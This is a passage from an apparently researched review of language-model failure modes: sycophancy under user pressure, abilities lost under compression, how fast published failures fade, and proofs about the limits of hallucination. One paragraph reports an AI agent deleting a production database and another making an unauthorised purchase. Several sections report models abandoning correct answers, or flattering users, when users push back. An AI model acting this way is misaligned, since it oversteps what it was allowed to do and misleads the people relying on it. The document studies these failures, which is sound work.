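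A simulated user then insisted on a plausible false answer for up to four turns, and Llama adopted it on 300 of the 313 questions. When it did, the researchers saved the conversation and asked the question again with different parts of the history included. In a follow-up on 46 such cases, Llama was right in 16 with the full history, and in 42 when the history contained only the original question and a neutral reply. The model could still produce the right answer in most of these cases, so it would be wrong to conclude from the first conversation alone that it lacked the fact.

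The effect varies between models. The same comparison showed no reliable difference in the Qwen and DeepSeek models tested. Across six larger models hosted by outside companies, 79 of 87 answers were right with the conversation history, compared with 75 in a fresh conversation.

Dutta and colleagues also compared 12 other wordings of the user's contradiction with their standard one. With these wordings, three models adopted the false answer less often, by an average of 13, 22 and 29 percentage points. For one model, the rate ranged from 22 points below the standard wording's rate to 8 points above it. Testing only the standard wording would have made all three models look more easily misled than they were with most of the alternatives.

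A model should change its answer when the user is right. The researchers tried a safeguard that asked the question again in two fresh conversations whenever the model changed its answer, and gave an answer only if both agreed. Cases in which a false answer persisted fell from 2 in 200 to none. But in a separate set of 200 cases where the user's correction was valid, right answers fell from 163 to none, because the fresh conversations no longer contained the user's evidence. Testers who reward a model only for never changing its answer will favour this failure to accept valid corrections.

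### What a damaged model loses first

Sometimes the model itself changes. Companies often compress a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware, either by pruning, which removes some of its weights, or by quantization, which stores the weights less precisely. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, studied which abilities go first. They took eight open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights and damaged them in seven ways. Four were random, such as adding noise or deleting layers, and three were compression methods in practical use. Each model faced 16 tasks in four answer formats. The results roughly fit one equation:

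**share of accuracy kept ≈ exp(−fragility × strength of damage)**

Here accuracy means accuracy above chance, and each combination of task and format has its own fragility. The kind of damage affects only the strength, so tasks should fail in the same order whatever the damage, and they mostly did. Within a model, the median correlation between the orders under two kinds of random damage was 0.90, and the correlation between the orders under compression and random damage was 0.875.

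How much accuracy a model loses under random damage depends heavily on the answer format. Writing an answer is typically 1.5 times as fragile as choosing it from a list, putting it in a simple software format is 2.5 times as fragile, and writing it twice with a comma between is 8 times as fragile. If a damaged model keeps 90% of its accuracy when it chooses from a list, it keeps about 85%, 77% and 43% in the other three formats. A company that tests a compressed model with multiple-choice questions may therefore overestimate how well it will write its own answers.

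Tasks also fail earlier if the intact model only narrowly prefers the right answer over the best wrong one. Within a task, the model loses facts with rare answers first. It was more likely to still name a country's capital correctly if the two often appeared together in a large public collection of training text. Overall accuracy can hide this loss because common knowledge makes up most of the score.

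People who rely on a compressed model's answers see few signs that compression has damaged it. The model still wrote fluently, and its confidence fell more slowly than its accuracy. When it named the wrong capital, it usually chose a city better known than the correct one. Compression can thus turn correct answers about obscure subjects into hallucinations that sound ordinary.

The shared order makes the losses partly predictable. Wang and Bagci used the effects of random damage and the compressed model's results on four tasks to predict its accuracy on the other 12. Their median error was 11 to 12 percentage points, compared with 20 to 21 if they assumed that every ability declined equally. But under GPTQ, a quantization method, the order had almost no correlation between models, and long tasks such as writing code did not keep a stable place in it. Wang and Bagci also damaged the models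 and did not change the meaning of the questions, so their results do not establish that rewording the questions would make the same abilities fail first.

### Are the tests artificial?

Critics have argued that perturbation tests exaggerate the problem. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and traced much of the apparent sensitivity to prompt wording to rigid scoring. Exact-string matching marks a correct synonym as wrong, so a change in the model's phrasing looks like a change in its knowledge. When another model judged the answers, accuracy varied much less between templates, and the ranking of the models was more stable.

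The same problem appears in other studies. Dutta and colleagues examined eight answers from one model that their strict grader had rejected, and three of them contained the correct answer in a full sentence. Wang and Bagci asked moderately damaged models to write each answer twice. Of the responses marked wrong, 83% broke the required format, and 79% of those still contained the right answer. A person can still use such a response, but a program that expects the exact format may stop working, so studies should count format errors and false answers separately.

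Model judges are also sensitive to wording, so their verdicts alone can't establish whether a model stays right when conditions change. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, judges agreed poorly when the researchers reworded the grading instructions. Some of the stability reported in *Flaw or Artifact?* could come from lenient judges. The best check is for people to read a sample of the answers that changed from right to wrong.

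Even with perfect scoring, users learn little from a test if its changes never happen in practice. Some clearly do happen, since customers phrase the same request in different ways, companies update their databases, and thousands of people ask the same question. But GPT-4o wrote the rewordings for the Princeton tests, and the scores don't show how closely they resemble those of real customers. Testers could take wordings from actual requests and weight them by how often they occur, which would bring the average closer to the failure rate in use.

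Rabanser and colleagues connect their measures to three incidents. They argue that a severity test could have revealed the danger before Replit's assistant deleted a production database, and that a check for required confirmations could have done the same before OpenAI's Operator agent made an unauthorised purchase. They also point to poor calibration and inconsistent answers to the same question in a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. These links are plausible, but the researchers made them after the incidents, when they already knew what to look for. Stronger evidence would come from scoring a group of agents before release and then checking whether those with lower scores fail more often at the same kind of work.

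## How long a known failure mode lasts

Developers release new models every few months, so a failure mode may have disappeared from the latest ones by the time people read about it, or it may last for years. Someone who has read that chatbots invent references needs to know whether the one they use still does.

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, took 50 widely cited findings about language models and repeated the original tests on 20 newer models. Almost half of the effects had largely disappeared.

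### Fifty findings, tested again

Researchers published the original findings between late 2022 and late 2025, according to UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in *Nature*. The findings cover reasoning, long documents, cultural bias and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear). Eight developers released the 20 newer models between July 2024 and September 2026. The models vary in size, and some have publicly downloadable weights.

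For each finding, Queen and Zou ran the same test on the newer models and compared the result with the original:

**relative effect = effect in newer models ÷ effect in the original paper**

A value of 1 means the effect is as strong as it was originally, and 0 means it has gone. They fitted a trend line to the results by release date and took its value for 30 September 2026. If that value was 0.2 or less, they classified the finding as expired.

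Suppose a 2023 paper reported that a model gave up its correct answer in 50% of conversations when the user objected. The finding has expired if the trend line has since fallen to 8%, a relative effect of 0.16, but not if it has fallen only to 20%, a relative effect of 0.4.

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, missing facts in the middle of long texts, fabricating references, giving up correct answers when challenged |
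| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Inventing names of software packages, hallucinating in niche subjects, failing at questions that combine two facts |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Model judges favouring their own text, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven "random" numbers |

UA.News reports that the expired findings lasted about 16 months on average after publication. Models stopped overcomplicating simple maths problems about six weeks after researchers described this failure. A tendency to describe Black women as resilient more often than other people lasted over three years.

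Most of the findings that no longer hold are about tasks that models could not do. Models' preferences and judgements have changed less, perhaps because developers can easily detect and penalise a counting error, while the people who rate a model's answers may well like praise and reward it. Models used as judges increasingly favour their own answers, which is a problem for research on failures because methods such as ProbeLLM rely on a model to check the answers.

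### Fabricated references

In 2023, Walters and Wilder checked whether the works cited in ChatGPT's short literature reviews existed. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and 55% of its citations were fake. Queen and Zou repeated this test, among others, by sending the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The recent models rarely fabricated citations, though some still did. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026), a blog post on the results, puts the leading models' fabrication rate at or near zero.

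The finding could count as "expired" with many more fakes than that. If the effect is the share of citations that are fake, the threshold is a fifth of 55%, or 11%, so a list of 40 references could still contain four fakes.

A September preprint, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), found much worse results. When asked to supply references for passages of biomedical text, the models fabricated 55% of the references, according to Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026). The 2023 figure is the same only by coincidence.

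Part of the gap could come from the tasks themselves, because a model that writes a literature review can choose papers it remembers well, while a model that has to support a given passage may not know a suitable paper. The studies also tested different sets of models, and an average over 26 models doesn't give the rate for any one of them. Queen and Zou's result is therefore best read as good news about recent models on one task. Fake references are still becoming more common in published papers. Maxim Topaz, who leads the Columbia University team behind the preprint, thinks this is probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

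### How far the results reach

Queen and Zou published their study as an interactive web page on 2 November 2026, without peer review. Turner points out that months of review would probably have made the results stale. But the study depends on 50 reconstructions of other people's tests, and a mistake in any of them could make an effect seem to disappear, so outside checks would be valuable.

The 44% is also not an estimate for failure modes in general, because Queen and Zou chose widely cited findings. Such findings tend to be striking, and a striking first result is often partly luck. A second test would then show a smaller effect even if the models had not changed. Queen and Zou report reproduction checks, but checking the original models becomes harder as companies withdraw those models. On 17 August 2026, Sarkar checked the 15 models named in his reproducibility study and found that ten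 were no longer available.

Publicity also gives developers a reason to fix a failure. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, says in Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* that AI companies spend their time "producing models that respond to observed problems". A model trained on the published prompts may pass those tests and still fail on similar questions. For example, it might learn how many Rs are in "strawberry" but still miscount the letters in a less commonly tested word. Testers could check for this by comparing the model's results on the published questions with its results on new questions of the same kind.

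Whether a failure seems to be gone can even depend on one word in the prompt. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) gave models 20 choices between two reasonable options, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow, and compared a neutral question with a statement that ended in "right?". By this measure, the old tendency to agree has reversed. Early GPT models agreed 4 percentage points more often with the statement, but recent ones agreed 28 points less often. Claude models went from 7 points more often to 32 points less often.

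But when Parikh replaced "right?" with "maybe?", all 45 models agreed more often than with the neutral question, by an average of 19.6 points. He notes that part of this increase may be because "maybe" weakens the statement itself. Still, a tester who used only "right?" would have concluded that newer models no longer lean towards agreement.

A falling average can also hide models that still fail often. If two of 20 models fabricate half their references and the other 18 fabricate none, the average is 5%, less than a tenth of the 2023 figure. Queen and Zou acknowledge that a finding can expire while the effect remains strong in some models. They count giving up correct answers when challenged among the expired findings, yet Llama 3.2 3B still did so on almost every question in tests by Dutta and colleagues.

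Parikh's results on social pressure also suggest a slower decline. In one of his conversations the user insists that 5 × 9 = 54, and in another begs for a backdated doctor's note. The oldest third of 38 models gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025. The newer rate is about half the older one, so it would not meet Queen and Zou's threshold for an expired finding, although the two studies measure somewhat different behaviour.

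### Changed behaviour and lost ability

An update can also make a model fail where it used to succeed. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The March version correctly identified 17077 as a prime number 97.6% of the time, and the June version only 2.4% (Fortune, 2023). GPT-3.5 improved from 7.4% to 86.8%. The results started a dispute over whether GPT-4 had got worse.

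Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost any capability. Its responses to certain prompts had changed, and users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same ability.

The prime number question is about 17077, which is prime, so a model that calls every number prime scores 100% and one that calls no number prime scores 0%, though neither can identify primes. If an update switches a model from the first habit to the second, its score falls from 100% to 0% even though it has lost no ability. To measure the ability, a tester would have to mix primes with other numbers.

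If a company's software relied on the model's old behaviour, the answers will be wrong until someone repairs the system, whether the model has lost an ability or only changed its behaviour. A new prompt may be enough to fix a change in behaviour, but it can't restore a lost ability.

A failure can become less common even if its cause remains. A model may invent fewer references because it knows more real papers, or only because it gives fewer references overall. In the second case, the failure could return as soon as a user insists on 20 references.

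User complaints are weak evidence that a model has changed. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* describes a study of more than 1.2 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. The researchers concluded that people had become more demanding.

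### Old models in new studies

Many studies test models that already have successors when the results appear. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old at publication (395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints). In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one tested model family already had a successor, but only three studies clearly repeated any tests on a newer model. Iacono chose the studies for variety, so these figures are not averages for the whole field.

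*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) covered far more papers. It identified 18,574 that evaluate language models and, where possible, rated the models they tested on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The median paper tested models about 10 points below the best one available at the time of testing, and this gap was growing by about 4 points a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 8 points apart on the same index.

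The size of the gap is uncertain, since only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of testing and Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the rest. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a rated model, the median gap was only 3.5 points. Readers can easily miss the problem, because about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general.

Gringras and Salahshoor write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". A study of an older model remains useful to people who still use that model. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* reports that most of the developer traffic through the company Vercel goes to models less than two months old. But Haiku 4.5, which has a successor, was still among the most widely used paid models there, at 20%.

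A finding about an older model may also hold for newer ones. In 2024 and again in 2025, Mesut Cicek and colleagues at Washington State University gave ChatGPT the same 719 hypotheses from business papers and asked whether the research supported them. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT* reports that accuracy rose from 76.5% with GPT-3.5 in the first round to 80% with GPT-5 mini in the second. But ChatGPT recognised only 13.6% of the unsupported hypotheses in the first round and 16.4% in the second.

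This weakness is hard to see in the overall scores because most of the hypotheses were supported. The figures imply that at least three quarters were, so a model that nearly always agreed with a hypothesis would score well. Either version would give little help to a manager who asks about a doubtful claim.

### Keeping a catalogue of failures current

Researchers who catalogue failure modes need to repeat their tests on new models, and this can be cheap. Parikh sends the same fixed prompts to every model and scores simple replies by exact match. Models score longer replies using a guide that a person has written and checked. His tests of chat models cost a median of three cents per model, and his tests of coding agents cost about two dollars per configuration.

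The fixed prompts let testers compare models, but they are public and may end up in training data, so Parikh recommends adding new scenarios alongside the old ones. This is easier when a catalogue describes a class of questions, because testers can keep writing new examples. If a new model answers a random sample of these examples without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its failure rate. A trend across other models can't provide that bound.

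A failure mode's description may stay useful longer than its measured rate. Reiter (2026), in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, expects claims about measured performance to hold for only a few months. Iacono notes that a pattern of errors may persist even when the score changes, and suggests retesting representative failures instead of repeating whole studies. Each entry also needs the exact model version, settings and date, because readers can't compare a rate with a later one without them. Only seven of Iacono's 40 studies identified the model version precisely.

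It is harder to tell how much a catalogue helps to remove the failures in it. The 22 findings might have expired because developers responded to their publication, or because newer models are more capable in general. Queen and Zou's results fit both explanations. Researchers could test this by publishing a random half of the failure modes they find and withholding the rest for a year. If both halves disappeared from new models equally fast, publication would probably have made little difference.

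## Why models state falsehoods, and what the impossibility proofs show

Recent models rarely invent references in a literature review, and many other well-known failures have faded too. Yet several mathematical proofs appear to show that hallucinations can't be eliminated entirely, and journalists have reported that they can't be stopped. Each proof depends on assumptions about the model, its training data and what counts as an error, and these determine how far it applies to a chatbot.

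### Facts that appear only once

Some facts follow from a rule. A model that has learned to compare numbers can tell that 17 is smaller than 124,398, even if nobody has written that down. Other facts are arbitrary, such as a stranger's birthday, and a model can learn them only from text that states them. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) worked out how often a base model must state falsehoods about arbitrary facts.

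Kalai and Vempala made the conditions as easy for the model as they could. Every training document is true and contains at most one arbitrary fact, and the world doesn't change. The model generates documents without prompts, so no prompt can mislead it. They also assume that false statements of the relevant kind vastly outnumber true ones, and that the training data contain no clues about which unseen statements are true.

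The result applies to a *calibrated* model, which here means one that reproduces the frequencies of the text it learned from. This differs from the usual meaning, which is that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, the statements that a calibrated model produces with a probability of about one in a million must each make up, on average, about one in a million of the statements in ordinary text. Pretraining pushes a model towards this kind of calibration, because a model can't predict text well without matching its frequencies.

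Under these conditions, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

**hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − 7/√n**

The hallucination rate is the share of documents the model generates that state a falsehood. The share of facts seen once is the number of facts that appear in exactly one training document, called *singletons*, divided by the number of training documents, n. Miscalibration measures how far the model departs from the frequencies in the text, on a scale from 0 to 1.

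The proof starts from the Good–Turing method, which can also estimate the chance of meeting a new failure mode. If 20% of the training documents contain a singleton, a fact that appears only once in the training data, then about 20% of new documents will contain a fact missing from that data. A calibrated model must therefore give a total probability of about 20% to statements that are not in its training data. The model cannot distinguish the true statements from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods.

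Suppose there are a million training documents, 200,000 of which contain a singleton, and a million false statements for every true one. If the model's miscalibration is 0.05, the bound is 0.2 − 0.05 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 0.14. At least 14% of the documents the model generates will then contain a falsehood, even though none of its training documents did.

A language model makes these errors because it imitates text well. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular café last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful. But if a model makes up whole sentences of this kind, almost all of them will be false.

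Nobody could prove a much higher minimum hallucination rate from the same assumptions. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple program that memorises the training facts and, with probability equal to the singleton share, produces a random unseen statement. The program is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than that share.

The bound also varies with the type of fact. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it describes. Most academic papers appear many times, in reference lists, on their authors' web pages and in search indexes. Kalai and Vempala therefore find no statistical reason for a model to invent references, and suggest that a model that does so may lack the capacity to store so many titles. Queen and Zou later found that recent models seldom fabricate references, which fits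 this account. There is also no statistical reason for a summary to contradict its source, because a system can check the summary against the source.

The bound covers only one cause of error, and real text is messier than the model in the proof. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that this messiness could even lower the minimum hallucination rate, for instance if documents that contain several related facts make hallucination less likely. They also warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, since developers can reduce it after pretraining.

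### Writing is harder than judging

In 2025, Kalai and Vempala, working with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, extended the argument to cover errors of every kind, allow prompts, and count "I don't know" as a valid response. They compare writing a response with the easier task of deciding whether a given response is valid.

Their "Is-It-Valid" test is half valid responses, drawn from the same source as the training text, and half errors, chosen at random from all the plausible wrong responses. A base model can take this test without further training. It accepts a response if its own probability of producing that response is above a threshold, and otherwise rejects it. For birthdays the threshold is 1/364, because each person has 364 wrong dates. If the training text contains no errors, every base model satisfies:

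**err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − max_c |V_c| / min_c |E_c| − δ**

Here c is a prompt, V_c is the set of valid responses to it, and E_c is the set of plausible wrong ones. The other terms are easiest to follow in Kalai and colleagues' example, where 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once.

| Term | Meaning | Birthday example |
|---|---|---|
| err | Probability that the model's response is an error | At least about 0.195 |
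| err_iiv | Share of the Is-It-Valid test that the model gets wrong | 0.10 |
| Top of the fraction | Largest number of valid responses to any prompt | 2 (the right date and "I don't know") |
| Bottom of the fraction | Smallest number of wrong responses to any prompt | 364 |
| δ | Difference between the model and the training text in the total probability of the responses that the model accepts | About 0 |

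The value 0.10 comes from the people whose birthdays the model has never seen. By the Good–Turing method, about 20% of new birthday questions will be about such people. On these questions, the model can do no better than chance at telling right dates from wrong ones. Whether it accepts every date or rejects every date, it misjudges half of the items. Even if it makes no mistakes about anyone else, its error rate on the test is 0.20 × ½ = 0.10. The bound is then 2 × 0.10 − 2/364 − δ, or about 0.195 − δ. A base model with δ close to zero will therefore give a false date for at least about 20% of birthday questions.

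The two ways to fail the test explain the factor of 2. One is to accept a wrong date, which the model does only if it would produce that date with a probability above 1/364. Each wrong date makes up only 1/728 of the test items about that person, so every one the model accepts adds at least twice as much to its error rate in writing as to its error rate on the test.

The other way to fail is to reject a right date. Suppose right dates that the model rejects make up 20% of the training text. They then make up 10% of the test, because only half of the test consists of valid responses. If δ is zero, the model must also give a total probability of 20% to responses that it rejects. At most two of these responses per person are valid, and each gets no more than 1/364, so at least 20% − 2/364 goes to wrong dates.

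A fuller version of the theorem also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples, to allow for chance in the choice of training data. In the birthday case, the guaranteed error rate is then about 8% with a million examples and 19% with a billion. The earlier bound guarantees nothing for birthdays at the 99% level, because it subtracts 300 × 1/364, or 0.82.

In the proof, the errors fall on people who don't appear in the training data at all. A model could have memorised the birthdays of people who appear once, and these singletons only help to estimate how often questions about absent people come up. The 20% is also a share of statements, not of people. If 200,000 people appear once each and 10,000 celebrities appear 80 times each, singletons make up 20% of the statements but 95% of the people. Users who mostly ask about obscure people will therefore see an error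 rate far above 20%.

A base model should have a small δ because pretraining tends to reduce it. If the model gave too little total probability to the responses it accepts, raising all of those probabilities slightly would improve its predictions, and training makes this kind of improvement. This explanation fits OpenAI's tests, in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and noticeably less so after post-training. However, multiple-choice tests don't measure the calibration of free text.

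### Errors that a better model can avoid

A model may also fail the Is-It-Valid test because it can't represent a pattern in the data. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man should continue with "his mind". A trigram model uses only the words "out of", so it makes the same prediction for both sentences. If they are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

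DeepSeek-V3's trouble counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK probably has a similar cause. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, went through the word letter by letter and found the single D.

A more capable model can stop miscounting letters, but it can't work out a birthday that appears nowhere in its training data. This may help explain why failures at tasks like counting have faded faster than some others. Hallucinations about obscure facts will probably last longer, unless the system can look up the answer or decline to give one.

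Kalai and colleagues list other causes. Models repeat falsehoods from their training text. Some questions take too much computation to answer, such as a request to decrypt a message without the key. Other questions are unlike most of the training text. For example, Kalai and colleagues suggest that some models may get the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier wrong because few training texts may ask it.

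### A truth built to contradict the model

The bounds on base models depend on how those models learn from text. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) made a much more general claim that covers any model a computer can run. They treat both the model and the truth as functions from inputs to outputs, where the truth, f, gives the one right output for each input. They count a model as hallucinating if, however long it trains, its output differs from f's on at least one input. They then ask whether any training procedure could produce a model that is right on every input, whatever f is.

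It can't, and the proof uses a method that Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to compare infinite sets. Number all the models, including every stage of their training, and number all the possible questions. Then write each model's answers in a row. In this small example, all the answers are whole numbers:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **3** | 2 | 1 | 9 |
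| Model 2 | 4 | **1** | 1 | 9 |
| Model 3 | 4 | 2 | **0** | 9 |
| Model 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | **8** |
| Truth A | 4 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Truth B | 4 | 3 | 2 | 10 |

Truth A is the diagonal with 1 added to each number. Model 1 is then wrong on question 1, model 2 on question 2, and so on, so no model in the list is right about everything. Truth B adds 1 to model 1's answer for question 1, to the higher of the first two models' answers for question 2, to the highest of the first three for question 3, and so on. Model 1 is now wrong on every question, model 2 from question 2 onward, and model 3 from question 3 onward, so in an infinite table every model is wrong infinitely often.

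A program can compute both truth functions by running the models. Xu and colleagues apply the argument to all models whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, which includes all existing language models, and show that there is one truth function on which they all err. They also apply it to any single model, however slow, but then the truth function depends on the model.

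"Hallucination is Inevitable" concludes that hallucination can't be eliminated in the real world because the functions in its proof are part of the real world. That inference is weak, because the proof shows that every model contradicts some possible set of correct answers, not that it contradicts the actual ones. If a model answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, the proof defines some other answer as correct. By the same standard, a pocket calculator would hallucinate, because some function other than addition always disagrees with its sums.

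The proof also works only if there are infinitely many questions. For any finite set of questions with fixed answers, such as all those of up to 1,000 characters, there is a program that gets every one right, because it could contain a list of the answers. Nobody could write a list that long, but the diagonal argument doesn't rule out such a program.

Xu and colleagues also give more natural examples, such as listing every string of n letters that uses only a and b. There are 2ⁿ of these strings, which for n = 50 is more than a quadrillion, so no existing model could finish the list. But a model that replied that the list was too long would not mislead anybody.

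Later papers have repeated the argument. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses the same construction and calls hallucination "pervasive rather than exceptional". But a proof that a model errs on infinitely many inputs doesn't show how often users will encounter those errors.

### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

An infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. Suppose half of all prompts are one character long, a quarter are two characters long, an eighth are three, and so on. Infinitely many possible prompts have more than 20 characters, but only about one prompt in a million is that long, so a model that failed on all of them and no others would almost never fail in use.

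Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, turned this observation into a theorem. They measure the probability that a model gives an unacceptable answer to a randomly drawn question. They prove that, for any target above zero, such as 1%, a suitable training method with enough good data will, with high probability, bring this error rate below the target. This holds whatever the correct answers are, even if no program could compute them all. Their result is therefore compatible with the diagonal argument, and both apply to the same models.

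"Good data" is a strong condition. Training questions must be drawn independently from the same source as users' questions, and every training answer must be acceptable. Suzuki and colleagues think they could relax the last requirement so that only the most frequent answer to each question has to be acceptable. Given good data, some amount is enough, but developers can calculate that amount in advance only if they know roughly how the lengths of users' questions are distributed.

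The proof relies on an impractical program that picks a length few questions exceed and memorises the answers to all the shorter questions in its training data. When it gets a question it hasn't memorised, it returns a blank. With enough data, almost every short question will have come up in training, so the program will rarely fail.

This training method needs an enormous amount of data, because the number of possible questions grows exponentially with their length. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 200 trillion strings of 10 characters and more than 10⁷¹ strings of 50. Suzuki and colleagues show that no other training method would work with much less data in the worst case, unless it relies on assumptions about language or the truth. Real models rely on regularities in language, so they learn from far less text, but the theorem doesn't cover how well they do.

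The theorem therefore proves that a suitable combination of data and training method exists, but not that anyone can obtain the data. Suzuki and colleagues claim more narrowly that if a model hallucinates often enough to cause trouble, the reason is its data or training method, not the diagonal argument. Their proof supports this claim well. They also accept that whether a very small probability of error is negligible depends on the use.

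Their reply does not affect the bounds on base models. Suzuki and colleagues set aside Kalai and Vempala's result, inaccurately describing it as one about training data that differ from the real world. Kalai and Vempala assume that the training documents come from the same source as all other text. The results are still compatible, because for a fixed set of facts, the share of singletons falls towards zero as the data grow, and the minimum hallucination rate falls with it. In practice, however, new arbitrary facts appear every day, and Kalai and Vempala note that even in very large datasets a steady share of items often appears only once.

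### Systems that decline to answer

If a blank counts as declining to answer, the memorising program never hallucinates, however little data it has, because it only repeats acceptable answers. More data only lets it answer more questions.

Kalai and colleagues show that hallucination is not inevitable by describing a system that never states a falsehood, as long as its stored answers are correct and stay correct. The system looks up answers to a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and uses a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8. It responds to everything else with "I don't know", so it would decline most of what people ask.

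The inequality for base models allows such systems because their δ is large. Suppose an assistant gives the right date for the 80% of birthday questions that its training data cover, and declines the other 20%. It accepts all of its responses, so their total probability is 100%. In training text that always states a date, the same responses have a total probability of 80%. δ is therefore 0.20, and the bound falls from about 0.195 to just below zero, so it no longer rules out an error rate of zero.

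Kalai and colleagues would call this assistant miscalibrated because it says "I don't know" far more often than its training text does. But in the everyday sense it is perfectly calibrated, because it is always right when it is confident. The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* can therefore mislead readers. The theorem allows a model with trustworthy confidence to avoid inventing arbitrary facts, but only if the model stops imitating the frequencies of its training text. Post-training can make this change, although many tests reward guessing over saying "I don't know".

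Declining to answer is less attractive when people want a model to write something new. An assistant that wrote only sentences from a verified list would be of little help with a biography or a business plan. But for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples will either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. Kalai and colleagues cite two theoretical studies of this trade-off, by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas.

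Some researchers don't accept the exception, because they count a refusal as a failure. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives the example of a model asked for a grammatical sentence that it cannot generate. Any sentence it produces contradicts the request, and a refusal leaves the task undone. Counting refusals as failures is a reasonable way to define the limits of what a model can do, but it is a poor way to define hallucination, because a refusal does not lead anyone to believe something false.

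Xu and colleagues accept that a model never hallucinates if it never answers, but they add that a model that answers even one question outside its training data will be wrong under some truth function. They also exempt systems that get information about the truth from elsewhere, such as a database or a search engine, though they consider it an open question how well this works on a large scale.

### What cannot be eliminated

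One limit holds even when the correct answers are the same for every model, rather than constructed to contradict a particular one. Xu and colleagues mention the problem of deciding whether one statement follows from another in first-order logic, a formal language that can express most of mathematics. Logicians have proved that no program can answer all such questions correctly. A model that always answers yes or no must be wrong on infinitely many of them, because if it were wrong on only finitely many, a programmer could correct those with a list and produce the program that logicians proved impossible.

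A program can avoid all false answers to the same questions by declining to answer some of them. It searches for a proof, answers "yes" if it finds one, and says "I don't know" if it runs out of time. So "hallucinations cannot be eliminated" is true if it means that no system can answer every possible question and always be right, but not if it means that every system must state falsehoods.

A base model that reproduces the frequencies of its training text will state falsehoods about arbitrary facts, at a rate close to or above the share of those facts that appear only once in the text. This rate can be substantial, and better training text won't eliminate it if the facts are still missing. The minimum does not apply to an assistant after post-training, which may decline to answer or look things up.

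A general model cannot always tell when to decline, which limits the usefulness of the exception for systems that do. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a mostly favourable newsletter review of the 2025 paper, raises this problem, objecting that Kalai and colleagues barely discuss questions unlike those in the training data. The reviewer's example alters a well-known riddle in which a father dies in a car accident and a surgeon refuses to operate on his son, saying "he is my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother. If the mother dies instead, the surgeon is obviously the father, but the reviewer reports that models have said the surgeon is the boy's other mother.

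The altered riddle resembles the original so closely that a model is unlikely to answer "I don't know". The reviewer doubts that hallucinations will fall "in any meaningful sense" until researchers solve this general problem. He also doubts that companies will adopt tests that expose weaknesses in their own products.

The objection does not affect the proof, which gives only a minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues expect higher rates when users' prompts differ from the training data. The objection does count against the hope that better tests alone would make models reliable. But the reviewer goes too far in suggesting that little can improve until the problem of unfamiliar questions is solved. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave far fewer wrong answers than o4-mini, mainly because it declined to answer more often, which did not require solving that problem.

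## How hallucination rates are counted, and what current figures say

How often a model declines to answer also strongly affects its published hallucination rate. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a rate of 86% on one knowledge test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*. GPT-5.5's rate was 17% on the hardest part of *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that compares a model's statements with a reference world the testers control.

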